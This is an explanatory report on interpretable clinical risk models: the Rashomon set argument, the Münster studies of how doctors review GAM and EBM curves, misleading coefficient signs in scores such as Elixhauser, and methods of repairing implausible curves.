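Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop GroupFasterRisk, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that accuracy and transparency don't have to conflict on structured data with meaningful predictors. On such data, she says, complex and simple models often perform about equally once the predictors are well prepared. She adds that reading a model helps its builders find and fix faults in the data, which makes the next version more accurate. GroupFasterRisk offers some support for her view because requiring risk to move in the medically expected direction improved the scores' accuracy on eICU.

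Her explanation for the near-ties starts from the number of good models. A finite set of records rarely picks out one best model. Many different models fit almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) worked this out formally in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. They take every model f in some large class whose error L(f) is within a small tolerance θ of the best model's error:

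L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

The collection of these models is the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The share of the whole class that belongs to it is the Rashomon ratio, r. Suppose the class also contains k simple models, scattered through it at random. The chance that at least one of them is in the set is then roughly

1 − (1 − r)^k

If there are a million simple models, and one model in 100,000 is nearly as good as the best, the chance that at least one simple model is that good is above 99.99%. The chance falls to about 0.01% if only one model in ten billion is that good.

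The mathematics is sound, but its conclusion depends on the two conditions. The first, that r is large, depends on the dataset and is very hard to measure for realistic models. The second, that simple models are scattered at random, is false. If risk rises at both ends of a temperature range, every straight-line model misses the pattern, however many complex models capture it. Semenova, Rudin and Parr also prove a version without random scattering, which instead requires the simple models to lie close enough to the complex ones. That version assumes most of what a hospital wants to find out, which is whether a simple model lies close to the best complex one.

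They suggest running several quite different methods and checking whether the results are similar. If they are, the set of near-equal models is probably large and a simple one is worth searching for. In the heart attack survey, ten methods scored within 0.0045 of one another, and the EBM was among the best. On the three EHRSHOT outcomes, the averages ranged from 0.719 to 0.824, so a simple model that performs as well as the best may not exist, at least with the available predictors.

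Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced the random forest, drew the opposite conclusion from the same observation. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he described how many different models can perform almost equally well, which he called Rashomon, but he held that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) takes a middle position, treating transparency as a restriction on which models a program may choose. The restriction lowers accuracy when every good model is outside the permitted group, but it can raise accuracy when data are scarce, because a program with fewer models to choose from has less room to fit noise. On this account, the effect of transparency on accuracy depends on the dataset.

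Models with similar AUCs can also disagree about individual patients. TabICL and the EBM had almost the same AUC in the survey, but the correlation between the foundation models' predictions and the EBM's was only about 0.83. A hospital that replaces one with the other will rank patients about as well overall, but it will change which patients it flags.

The evidence fits Rudin's claim well for tables of a few dozen meaningful predictors, where a well-built additive model usually comes within 0.01 of boosted trees. The evidence is much weaker for long records, which are also structured data because every diagnosis and drug has a code and a meaning. A defender of the claim can always reply that nobody has searched hard enough for a simple model, which is partly true for long records but does not help a hospital that has measured a gap of 0.05 on its own patients. The methods of Jia and colleagues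 and of Pigot and colleagues are more useful, because they take the curves and combinations that the opaque model found and test them in a transparent one. If the gap closes, the hospital can use the transparent model. If it does not, the opaque model is probably using combinations of three or more findings, or information that the transparent model never received.

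## Asking clinicians to inspect the model

A hospital gains little from a transparent model unless someone reads it, recognizes a bad curve and decides what to do about it. Two projects at University Hospital Münster in Germany tested how well doctors can do this. In the first, doctors understood most of what the curves showed but could not agree which ones to keep. In the second, a small team reviewed a whole model and found a fault in the data, along with many curves the team could not explain.

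### Twelve doctors and eight curves

Hegselmann and colleagues trained a GAM with two-predictor terms on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They then asked twelve doctors from their hospital's anaesthesia and intensive care department to review part of it as if for clinical use. Four had a research background, four were specialists and four were residents. A ten-minute video explained how to read the curves.

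The doctors saw four single-predictor curves and four two-predictor terms. The study team had chosen them so that half agreed with medical knowledge and half clearly contradicted it. For each one, the doctors read off some values, judged three to five yes-or-no statements, decided whether to include it in the model and rated how certain they were that they understood it. One statement about breathing rate, for example, was that 35 breaths a minute carried a lower risk than 30.

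The doctors judged 83% of the statements correctly. Guessing would get half of them right, so people who knew about two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score 83%. Their median certainty was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels, and Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand the curves. Specialists judged 89% of the statements correctly and residents 78%, but each group had only four doctors, so the difference may be due to chance. Curves that contradicted medical knowledge were about as easy to understand as the others.

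The doctors' decisions about which curves to include hardly agreed at all. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The twelve doctors scored 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10.

To see how low that is, suppose ten of the twelve doctors had voted to keep each of the four sound curves, and ten had voted to drop each of the four that contradicted medical knowledge. Alpha would be 0.40, falling to 0.19 with majorities of nine to three and 0.04 with eight to four. Hegselmann and colleagues do not report the votes for each curve, but the doctors as a group cannot have separated the sound curves from the suspect ones by much more than eight to four.

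Hegselmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different standards. Some doctors included most of the curves and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others accepted only curves that matched what they knew. The researchers had expected low agreement because they asked only whether the doctors would include the curve, without giving any criteria. If a hospital asks one doctor to approve a model in this way, the result will depend mostly on how strict that doctor is.

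### What the doctors wanted to see

In written comments, the doctors explained what made the curves hard to judge. The two most common complaints, made seven times each, were that two-predictor terms showed only a weak signal and that risk jumped up and down with small changes in a measurement. Five comments were about odd behaviour at very high or very low values. Others objected to the log-odds scale and to predictors that nobody uses at the bedside, such as the standard deviation of oxygen saturation over 48 hours.

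One doctor asked how many patients each part of a curve was based on, and another wanted to know more about the patients as a group. The counts matter because a spike based on six patients is probably noise, whereas the same spike in 600 patients needs an explanation. The software could show patient counts and confidence intervals, but the researchers left them out to keep the questionnaire simple. The software also divided measurements into as many as 256 bins, which made some of the jumps more likely.

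With 714 predictors, the GAM had an AUC of 0.872, about the same as the best neural network on that task. Shortening it to 34 predictors so that doctors could review it lowered the AUC to 0.850. Logistic regression with the same 34 predictors had an AUC of only 0.794, so the shorter GAM kept most of the benefit of flexible curves.

### Reviewing a whole model

The second Münster project, from 2022, used an EBM to predict which intensive care patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Of the 15,589 stays in the records, 5.7% had that outcome. An automated procedure reduced 1,423 candidate predictors to 80 single-predictor curves and five two-predictor terms. A senior intensive care physician, a senior physician who ran the department's data systems, and the model's developer then reviewed all 85 together.

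Before starting, the team agreed to look for four kinds of problem: curves that reproduced an unfair difference in care, contained an artefact, contradicted medical knowledge or were impossible to interpret. They looked at histograms of the patients and confidence intervals alongside the curves. The review took four hours, or about three minutes per curve. At that pace, one team would need about 223 hours to review the 4,456 terms in Caruana and colleagues' readmission model.

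The Münster team found problems in 33 of the 85 curves and removed 18. Curves with several problems count more than once in the table.

| Problem | Curves with the problem | Curves removed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair difference in care | 0 | 0 |
| Artefact | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Cannot be interpreted | 17 | 10 |

The most useful discovery was that in 2019 the hospital had changed how it measured partial thromboplastin time, a test of how quickly blood clots. The histograms showed the change, which meant the five curves the model had learned from earlier results no longer applied. Nobody on the project had raised the problem before. A plot of the test results by year would have revealed the change without any model, but the review led two doctors to look closely at the test.

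Finding no unfair differences is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. The program had not selected the patient's sex as a predictor, so reviewers had no curve for sex to inspect. If a model picks up a difference in care through several laboratory values, each of their curves will look ordinary to a reader.

### Invented explanations and deference

The Münster team noticed two habits in its own discussions. One was explaining curves without clear evidence. Suppose a curve shows more readmissions among patients who received drugs for constipation. A doctor could say that opioids cause constipation and that patients who still need opioids are sicker. If the curve sloped the other way, the doctor could say that patients who receive these drugs are eating again and recovering. Because the doctor could explain either result, the explanation is no evidence that the curve is right. The pneumonia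 doctors explained the asthma rule in the same way, without testing their explanation.

The team's other habit was to trust the model more when a curve was harder to understand. A doctor can object to a curve that shows risk falling as blood pressure collapses, but would struggle to say what is wrong with a curve for the three-day trend in base excess, a measure of acid in the blood. The team found it harder to justify removing curves like the second and tended to assume that they showed something useful.

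The counts fit this explanation. The team removed ten curves as impossible to interpret, including all five two-predictor terms. It removed only five of the twelve single-predictor curves it could not interpret, leaving seven in a model whose main attraction was that people could read it. By contrast, it removed six of the eight curves with artefacts. Deference cannot be the whole explanation, because the team had also decided to remove a curve only if the problem was clear and affected many patients.

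The team also found it unnatural to judge one finding at a time. At the bedside, a doctor considers a low blood pressure together with the patient's pulse, drugs and history, but each curve shows the effect of one measurement with everything else held fixed. The three reviewers decided by discussion, so there is no measure of how much they agreed at first. They expected another team to make different choices.

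### What the review did to accuracy

The team reported that its inspection had improved performance on the test patients, but the results for each version of the model were less favorable.

| Model | Precision-recall area | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EBM, all 1,423 single-predictor curves | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| EBM, best 80 single-predictor curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| EBM, those 80 and five two-predictor terms | 0.113 | 0.646 |
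| EBM after review, 67 single-predictor curves | 0.119 | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees, all 1,423 predictors | 0.123 | 0.665 |

The review raised the AUC from 0.646 to 0.680, but the model had scored 0.681 before the program added five two-predictor terms. Dropping those terms accounts for essentially all of the gain, and a developer could have dropped them without consulting a doctor, because they had made the results worse. The review also removed 13 single-predictor curves, which left the AUC unchanged and lowered the precision-recall area from 0.130 to 0.119. All these differences are uncertain, since most of the scores varied by 0.02 or more between periods.

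The doctors removed 13 curves with little or no measurable loss of performance. This matters because a hospital might fear that acting on clinicians' objections would ruin a model. But a test on past records could not show whether the doctors chose the right curves, just as it could not have revealed the asthma problem.

### Why a "wrong" sign may not be an error

Reviewers are most likely to object when a finding they consider dangerous appears to lower the risk. Sometimes they have found a fault, as with asthma. But a coefficient describes what a finding adds after the model accounts for its other predictors, so its sign can change when a modeller adds or removes one.

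The following example is invented. Complicated hypertension is high blood pressure that has damaged the heart or kidneys, so many patients who have it also have heart failure.

| Patients | Share with heart failure | Deaths with heart failure | Deaths without heart failure | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated hypertension | 80% | 8% | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| No complicated hypertension | 5% | 10% | 2% | 2.4% |

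Patients with complicated hypertension die nearly three times as often as those without it. A logistic regression with hypertension as its only predictor gives it a coefficient of about +1.07. Adding heart failure as a second predictor changes the coefficient for hypertension to about −0.24, because patients with hypertension die slightly less often than those without it, both among patients who have heart failure and among those who don't. Both models describe the data correctly, but in the second, the coefficient for heart failure accounts for most of the risk.

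The same reversal occurs in real records. Sharma, Schwendimann and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Charlson and Elixhauser comorbidity indices with different weightings*, analysed about six million hospital stays in Switzerland and used half of them to fit a model of death in hospital. In that half, coders had recorded complicated hypertension for 15.4% of the patients who died and 7.3% of the survivors, so the raw odds of death were about 2.3 times as high with the condition as without it. In the model, which included 28 other conditions, the odds were 21% lower with the condition. For heart valve disease, the raw odds were about 2.5 times as high, but the odds in the model were 8% lower.

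The Table 2 fallacy is the mistake of treating every coefficient in such a model as the separate effect of its variable. Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularized the name in 2013, and it refers to the second table of medical papers, where these coefficients often appear. As *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains, variables in one model can play different causal roles, so their coefficients do not all mean the same thing. Age is a confounder of kidney disease and death because it makes both more likely, so including it gives a better estimate of the effect of kidney disease. Creatinine is a mediator because it reflects the damage through which kidney disease harms the patient. If the model includes creatinine, the coefficient for kidney disease measures only the harm that creatinine does not capture. A collider is a common result of two other variables, and adjusting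 for it can create an association between them that does not otherwise exist.

The error has had consequences outside hospitals. *Lost without a cause* describes a study of COVID-19 deaths among 17 million people that put age, habits and illnesses into one regression. In the results, current smokers appeared to be at lower risk than other people. The researchers cautioned against interpreting the results causally, but some readers did, and the policies that followed may have put vulnerable people at greater risk. One likely reason for the smoking result is that the regression also included chronic illnesses that smoking causes, so it attributed much of smoking's harm to those illnesses. According to *Lost without a cause*, the regression would have been unobjectionable if people had used it only for prediction.

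Overlapping predictors, such as the GCS total and its separate parts, cause a related problem. The Münster readmission model had five separate curves for base excess and four for blood pH, all of which concern the blood's acid balance. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* describes the general problem using measures of social class. If readers take each coefficient as the effect of what is unique to its measure, whatever the measures share seems to have no effect. Reviewers should therefore see the nine acid-balance curves together.

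### Obesity and AIDS in the Elixhauser score

The Elixhauser comorbidity score has some of the strangest-looking signs in a widely used transparent model. Researchers use it to allow for patients' other illnesses when they compare hospitals or treatments. The US version covers 38 conditions and has one set of weights for death in hospital and another for readmission within 30 days. HCUP's *Elixhauser Comorbidity Software Refined for ICD-10-CM User Guide, v2025.1* (2024) lists weights derived from millions of hospital stays in 2018. (HCUP is the Healthcare Cost and Utilization Project, a US government programme.)

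| Condition | Weight for death in hospital | Weight for readmission |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS | −4 | +5 |
| Obesity | −7 | −2 |
| Drug abuse | −7 | +6 |
| Depression | −9 | +2 |
| Metastatic cancer | +23 | +11 |

No doctor believes that AIDS or depression helps people survive a stay in hospital, even when a model gives these conditions negative weights. The guide calls negative weights protective only "in the context of the model", and *New Morbidity and Comorbidity Scores based on the Structure of the ICD-10* describes the negative weights in an earlier version as a product of the statistical method.

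Other conditions in the score probably account for part of the AIDS weight. People with advanced AIDS often lose a lot of weight, and some develop lymphoma. The score adds 14 points for weight loss and 6 for lymphoma, so a patient with all three conditions has a total of +16, and the −4 alone would be misleading about how the score treats that patient. The AIDS weight also isn't negative in every analysis. An earlier set of weights from a Canadian hospital gave AIDS a zero, as did the Swiss analysis.

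Obesity needs a different explanation, because its raw association with death is also negative. In the Swiss records, 1.4% of the patients who died had a code for obesity, compared with 2.3% of survivors. Hospital coding may be responsible. Sharma and colleagues suggest that coders are more likely to record milder conditions, such as hypertension and some anaemias, when a patient has few serious problems. Kaier, Hazard and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven reweighting of the Charlson and Elixhauser comorbidity indices*, found negative weights for obesity, hypertension and depression at a German hospital, and suggest that staff document such conditions more completely in planned, less urgent admissions. An obesity code would then partly indicate that the patient had come in for a routine operation. Age may also matter, because the regression behind the US weights seems to have included only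 the listed conditions, not age. A condition that is common among younger patients could therefore get a negative weight because those patients are less likely to die.

These explanations are plausible, but like those the Münster doctors gave, they are untested in the three sources. A hospital could test the coding explanation by estimating the obesity weight separately for planned and emergency admissions. If the effect disappears within each group, the code was a proxy for the type of admission.

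Opaque models contain such effects as well. In *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, Habbous, Austin and colleagues (2026) predicted death within a year for 12 million adults in Ontario. Of the 405 people with AIDS, 30 died (7.4%), compared with 1% of the whole population. Yet in their best model, an opaque set of boosted trees, AIDS slightly lowered the predicted risk. They found this by having the model predict everyone's risk twice, once as if nobody had AIDS and once as if everybody did, and averaging the difference. They note that opacity usually hides such effects.

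A reviewer can use a coefficient with an odd sign as a reason to check the records without treating it as a causal effect, and the asthma coefficient was useful in this way. Sharma and colleagues write that interpreting a single coefficient from their model is not meaningful, so a sceptic could argue against inspection on the grounds that a clinician who reads one gains only a false sense of understanding. The sceptic would be right about causes, as nobody should conclude from a coefficient that treating a patient's hypertension would raise the risk of death.

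Reviewers can use the raw death rate to decide what to check. If patients with the finding die more often but the coefficient is negative, as with complicated hypertension, another predictor probably accounts for the same risk. The modeller can confirm this by refitting the model without that predictor. If the patients also die less often in the raw data, as with asthma and obesity, the reviewers should look for effects of treatment, coding or age.

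The reviewers' next step depends on how the hospital will use the model. As with asthma, a negative weight for obesity may be harmless in a forecast of total deaths but dangerous in a rule for deciding who can go without intensive care. Even a harmless negative weight can make users trust the model less, and Kaier and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to explain to clinicians why a disease appears to reduce risk. They recommend publishing the weights and judging the score by its overall performance.

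### How to run a review

Neither Münster project compared ways of running a review, so a hospital has to learn from the difficulties that arose in them. The following steps address the main ones.

1. Write down what the model is for and what would disqualify a curve, before anyone sees the results. The four Münster criteria are a good start, but "affects many patients" is too vague. A hospital might instead remove a curve if the fault covers at least 5% of patients and changes their predicted risk by more than a fifth. It should also decide in advance what happens to a curve that nobody can interpret. Removing it unless accuracy clearly suffers would counter the tendency to defer to the model.

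2. Let clinicians choose the candidate predictors. They can replace unfamiliar summaries, such as the standard deviation of a measurement, with ones that they use at the bedside. Two-predictor terms should go in only if they improve accuracy on patients the model has not seen. A list of 40 curves takes about two hours to read at the Münster pace.

3. Prepare one sheet for each curve. It should show the number of patients and of outcomes in each part of the range, a confidence interval, the normal range and the raw outcome rate. Results by year would expose a change like the one in the clotting test. Curves for closely related measurements belong on the same sheet, and a few worked examples in percentages will help readers who are not used to log-odds.

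4. Ask each reviewer to sketch the expected shape before looking at the curve. A doctor who has already drawn a rising line will find it harder to claim afterwards that a falling one makes sense. The developer can also slip in two or three curves turned upside down. If the reviewers accept and explain those, their approval of the others means little.

5. Have at least three clinicians vote separately to keep, investigate or remove each curve, and only then discuss the ones on which they differ. Separate votes stop a senior doctor from settling the matter by speaking first. They also show whether the criteria are working, because an alpha near zero means that the reviewers are still applying different standards.

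6. Record the reason for every decision, including decisions to keep a curve that someone questioned. If the reason is an explanation, such as "these patients reach intensive care sooner", the record should name the data that would test it and the person who will look. Until someone has done so, the explanation should stay marked as untested.

7. Measure accuracy and calibration after each group of removals, not just at the end. In Münster, this would have separated the gain from dropping the two-predictor terms from the effect of the doctors' other choices.

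8. Repeat the review whenever the hospital retrains the model. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest a regular cycle, perhaps monthly. Reviewers can save time by looking only at curves that have changed shape and at predictors that the hospital has begun to measure or record differently.

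## Repairing an implausible coefficient or curve

When reviewers reject a coefficient or a curve, the modeller should first find out whether the odd result comes from the records. Possible repairs range from recoding one predictor to collecting new data. A hospital should start with the smallest repair that deals with the cause, because a small change is easier to check.

### Equally accurate models can draw different curves

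*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* compared programs for fitting GAMs on ten datasets. Four of the programs had average AUCs within 0.002 of one another, but similarly accurate models sometimes had contradictory curves. In data on criminal defendants in Florida, one GAM showed almost no effect of race on reoffending, while another showed a strong effect, although its AUC was only 0.002 lower.

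The researchers tested which programs to believe by replacing the real outcomes with simulated ones generated from known curves, then measuring how closely each program recovered those curves. An EBM and a GAM made of splines (smooth curves) had almost the same AUC for the real deaths in the pneumonia records, 0.853 and 0.852. In the simulations, the EBM's lowest score was 40 and the spline GAM's was 4, on a scale from 0 for the least faithful program to 100 for the most faithful.

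Splines tend to smooth away real jumps, and tree-based programs sometimes add false ones. In one simulation, the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, but the EBM drew a jump at 225. A modeller who sees a suspicious bump should refit the data with a different kind of GAM. If the bump disappears and the AUC does not change, the records are not enough to tell whether it is real, and smoothing it does little harm. If both models show the bump, it is probably in the records, and the modeller then has to find out whether illness, treatment or recording caused it.

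### Recoding values and separating the missing ones

Recoding is the right repair when a recorded value doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Caruana and colleagues noticed that 91% of the pneumonia patients had a recorded heart rate of 0 and none had a rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the database used 0 for both normal and missing values. A modeller can put those zeros in a category called "normal or not measured" and draw the curve only for the abnormal rates.

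The hospital then has to code new patients in the same way. If a bedside monitor sends a rate of 80 and no one converts it to the "normal" category, the model will use a part of the curve that is based on no patients. Any recoding of the GCS, such as using scores from before sedation, also has to be applied to new patients.

When someone has filled in missing values with a number, the remedy is to give those values their own category. With the filled-in PF ratios in MIMIC-II, the EBM confined the error to the sharp drop at 332, but the spline model distorted its curve from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk of patients whose ratios had actually been measured in that range. A separate category stops untested patients from affecting the curve, although the category's risk becomes outdated when testing habits change.

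Leaving a missing measurement unfilled also involves an assumption. *Designing Optimal Mortality Risk Prediction Scores that Preserve Clinical Knowledge* (Arzeno, Lawson and colleagues, 2014) presents a score that treats a missing measurement as perfectly healthy, so it adds nothing to the risk. That assumption is reasonable if doctors skip the test only for people who look well.

### Forcing the curve to move in one direction

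A monotonicity constraint allows predicted risk to move in only one direction as a finding gets worse. It suits findings such as the GCS, for which doctors agree on the direction across the whole range.

*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) describes boosted trees trained without constraints to predict whether bladder cancer would return. The researchers made one finding worse for each patient, left the others unchanged and checked whether the predicted risk fell. Adding carcinoma in situ, an aggressive flat tumour, lowered the predicted risk in 90% of these tests, by as much as 20 percentage points. Logistic regression had the same problem, with a negative coefficient for carcinoma in situ in all 50 training runs. Adding constraints removed every such reversal, as their design guarantees.

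The boosted trees reversed the effect of the number of tumours in about 20% of tests, even though patients with more tumours had more recurrences in the raw data. Constraining the direction of the effect is easy to defend in this case because the reversal conflicted with both the doctors' judgement and the records. When the raw data show the same reversal, a constraint hides it without explaining it.

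A correct constraint usually reduces accuracy only slightly and may improve it. When Zhu and colleagues constrained a few predictors in their intensive care scores, the AUC in the eICU hospitals rose from 0.840 to 0.844 with 10 predictors, from 0.857 to 0.859 with 15 and from 0.863 to 0.864 with 40. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a comparison on several sets of credit records, found that properly specified constraints reduced accuracy modestly and often negligibly.

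Many findings are dangerous at both extremes, but the constraints in Zhu and colleagues' program cannot yet represent this U-shaped risk. Their 15-predictor score gives 9 points to a patient whose lowest breathing rate was above 17 a minute and none to one whose rate fell below 9.5. Giving no points for very slow breathing is an error, because it can be an emergency, and requiring risk to always rise with the breathing rate would prevent the score from correcting it.

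A modeller can also apply the constraint after training. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) does this with isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve to the original that only rises or only falls. When neighbouring steps go in the wrong direction, the method replaces them with their average, weighted by the number of patients, and repeats this until no reversals remain.

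The closest curve without a reversal is not always the right one, because it can spread an error from a larger group to a smaller one. The invented hospital records sedated patients as a GCS of 3, so the model predicts a 25.5% risk of death at a score of 3 and 40% at a score of 5. Suppose 1,000 patients have a 3, 200 have a 5 and none have a 4. Averaging their log-odds removes the reversal by giving both groups a risk of about 28%. The prediction for patients with a 5, which was correct at 40%, is now 12 percentage points too low, while the prediction for those in a true coma, half of whom die, has barely improved. Raising the value at 3 to match the value at 5 would also have removed the reversal, without changing the correct part of the curve.

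### Redrawing the curve by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program for making such edits. A user can select part of a risk curve and drag it, join its ends with a straight line, level it with its neighbour, make it monotone or set it to zero. The program immediately recalculates accuracy for all patients and for those the edit affects.

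A physician on the team used it on a model trained on data from 26,564 children to predict whether staff would treat a child for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped slightly between 103°F and 104°F (39.4°C to 40°C). The team suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked, delaying treatment beyond the period the model covered. The physician levelled the dip so the model would not make these children look healthier than they were.

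The choice of tool matters because some edits erase useful information. For breathing rates above normal, the physician made the curve monotone instead of drawing a straight line through it. A straight line would have removed the original plateau at moderately raised rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who do not need sepsis treatment.

How someone redraws a curve also depends on which mistakes they consider worse. Predicted risk fell when blood pressure was more than 15 points below normal for the child's age, so the physician raised that part of the curve. Only 19 of the 5,000 children on screen had readings more than 20 points below normal, and most of these were probably errors. The physician preferred false alarms to missed cases of sepsis. Wang and colleagues say they might make the opposite choice in prostate cancer screening, where false positives do more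 harm.

The team also edited the pneumonia model, in which predicted risk rose by 4.89 percentage points between the ages of 86 and 87. They replaced the jump with a gradual rise from 81 to 87, so that patients just under 87 would not miss care. If the jump arose because doctors treated the oldest patients differently, the edit smooths the predictions but does not remove the difference in care. The hospital should investigate the cause of such a jump as well as smooth it.

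### Setting a term to zero and retraining without it

If a predictor's estimated effect is an artefact and nobody knows the true effect, the modeller can set its term to zero. This differs from dropping the predictor and retraining the model, because retraining lets other predictors take on the effect that the modeller wanted to remove.

In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 pneumonia patients have asthma, and 900 of those take salbutamol, an asthma drug. Another 300 patients take it for other lung conditions. In the records, 6% of the asthma patients and 11% of the others died, and both rates were the same with or without the drug. A logistic regression with both predictors gives asthma a coefficient of −0.66 and salbutamol a coefficient of 0.

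| | Asthma, salbutamol | Asthma, no salbutamol | No asthma, salbutamol | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 300 | 8,700 |
| Original prediction | 6% | 6% | 11% | 11% |
| Asthma coefficient set to zero | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Retrained without asthma | 7.3% | 10.9% | 7.3% | 10.9% |

Without the asthma variable, the retrained model has a coefficient of −0.45 for salbutamol, because most people who take it have asthma. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it would send home all 1,000 asthma patients under the original model and none of them under the model with the zeroed coefficient. Under the retrained model, it would send home 900 of them, along with 300 patients without asthma whom it would have admitted under the original model. A reviewer would also find the fault harder to spot, since a negative coefficient for a drug that helps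 people breathe looks sensible.

Requiring the asthma coefficient to be zero or higher during training would produce the same predictions as dropping it, because the program would set it to zero and shift its effect to salbutamol. The EBM software's developers report in *Monotone models*, a GitHub discussion thread, that constraining a model during training tends to shift the blocked effect to correlated predictors. They suggest that constraining the finished curve may work better.

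Setting a term to zero can also leave part of the effect in other terms. An EBM tends to spread an effect across correlated predictors, so asthma and salbutamol might both have negative terms from the start. The modeller has to check all the related terms before treating the repair as complete.

Each curve in a GAM averages zero across patients, so a value of zero means average risk. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the program, gives an example repair that raises the value for asthma from −0.2 to 0. If a tenth of patients had asthma, the value for everyone else would be about +0.02, so asthma would still look very slightly protective after the repair. Setting both values to zero removes the difference.

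Dropping a predictor makes sense when the hospital will not have it at the time of prediction or cannot record it reliably. However, dropping it can increase error more for some groups than for others. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* reports that dropping sex from an EBM trained on income data raised the prediction error by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. On the Florida records, dropping race raised the error by 0.1% overall but by 6% for Asian defendants, although there were only 31 of them.

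### Removing predictors from an opaque model

An opaque model has no separate term to edit, so its developers usually repair it by dropping predictors and retraining. *A hierarchical expert-guided machine learning framework for clinical decision support systems* (Farzaneh, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) tried this with boosted trees that predicted death or severe disability six months after a brain injury. The data covered 831 clinical trial patients and 62 candidate predictors.

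They first retrained the model on 1,000 random resamples of the patients and used SHAP, a post-hoc method, to check whether each predictor's effect stayed consistent. Only 21 predictors had consistent effects. Creatinine, white blood cell count and potassium had been among the most influential predictors, but their effects were unstable. A neurologist who specialized in critical care then rejected three of the 21 (substance abuse, gastrointestinal disease and platelet count) because their effects contradicted medical knowledge.

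| Predictors | AUC, training patients | AUC, test patients |
|---|---|---|
| All 62 | 0.937 | 0.8094 |
| 21 stable | 0.908 | 0.8046 |
| 18 after the physician's review | 0.891 | 0.8085 |

The AUC fell on the training patients but hardly changed on the test patients, which suggests that the discarded predictors had mostly helped the model fit noise. The test group had only about 208 patients, so each test AUC is uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction. The study therefore shows that removing the predictors did not ruin the model, but it could not have detected a small drop in AUC.

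The researchers measured the effect of substance abuse on the model's predictions by switching that variable on and off for every test patient. Switching it on lowered the predicted risk of a poor outcome by 1.4 percentage points on average and by up to 4.2. Patients labeled with substance abuse were younger and had somewhat less severe head injuries, which may explain the association. The published AUCs do not show whether other predictors reproduced the effect after retraining.

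Farzaneh and colleagues feared that a lower predicted risk would lead doctors to treat these patients less aggressively. But they note that most people with severe brain injuries die after doctors withdraw life support, and that experienced specialists often overestimate the chance of a poor outcome. For a decision about life support, a prediction that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low, and removing the variable raises the predictions for people who abuse substances. The variable may even have been correctly informative, because if some of these patients were drunk when staff assessed them, alcohol could have made their injuries look worse than they were. Farzaneh and colleagues do not consider this possibility, and only one physician judged the variables.

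### Collecting better data

Sometimes no change to the model can help because the records lack the necessary information. In the brain injury study, one test patient with a predicted risk of 27% died after developing pneumonia nearly three months after the injury, and a patient in the training data was shot dead at about the same point. Both deaths counted as poor outcomes of brain injury. Farzaneh and colleagues could not separate such cases because the dataset did not consistently record later illnesses and events.

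A hospital can start recording missing information, such as the cause of death or whether a patient was sedated when scored. Few patients will have this information at first, so curves based on them will be uncertain, and the hospital should not combine old and new records as if they were equivalent. If treatment caused the effect, the new data have to come from a trial or from comparable patients who were treated differently.

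### Why a repaired model can score worse and still be better

Training fits a model as closely as possible to past outcomes, so almost any edit makes the fit a little worse. When Wang and colleagues raised the predicted risk for pneumonia patients older than 100, accuracy fell by 0.0004, which is two more errors among 5,000 patients. They expected the edited model to do better on new patients, but did not test this.

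The loss of accuracy can be much larger among the patients the repair is meant to protect. In the salbutamol example, the model with the zeroed coefficient predicts 110 deaths among the 1,000 asthma patients, of whom 60 died, so it is less well calibrated than the original. But those 60 deaths occurred under hospital care. In the earlier invented example, sending such patients home raised the number to 250, and using the repaired model would keep them in hospital. Past records cannot show this benefit because they contain no outcomes for such patients sent home.

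Someone could use this argument to excuse any bad edit, so the hospital should decide in advance for which patients the score ought to get worse. Zeroing the asthma coefficient should raise the predictions for asthma patients and change nothing else. If calibration also worsens among patients without asthma, the repair has had an unintended effect.

A repair for a recording fault should pass a stricter test. If sedated patients' scores have distorted the GCS curve, the repaired model should predict better among patients whose scores staff recorded correctly, or at a hospital with different recording habits. If it does not, the explanation for the distortion was probably wrong.

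### When the expert is wrong

The main objection to editing is that it lets an expert overrule the data, even though a surprising effect may be real. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people who live past 100 may have genes that help them recover from pneumonia, in which case the edit overstates their risk. One data scientist who tried GAM Changer worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

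Experts also disagree about edits, as the Münster doctors did about which curves to keep. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the program on a loan repayment model that gave people with very little debt a lower chance of repaying. Five thought the pattern made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed it anyway, one because the curve ought to run in a single direction and the other to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. A third kept it, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first.

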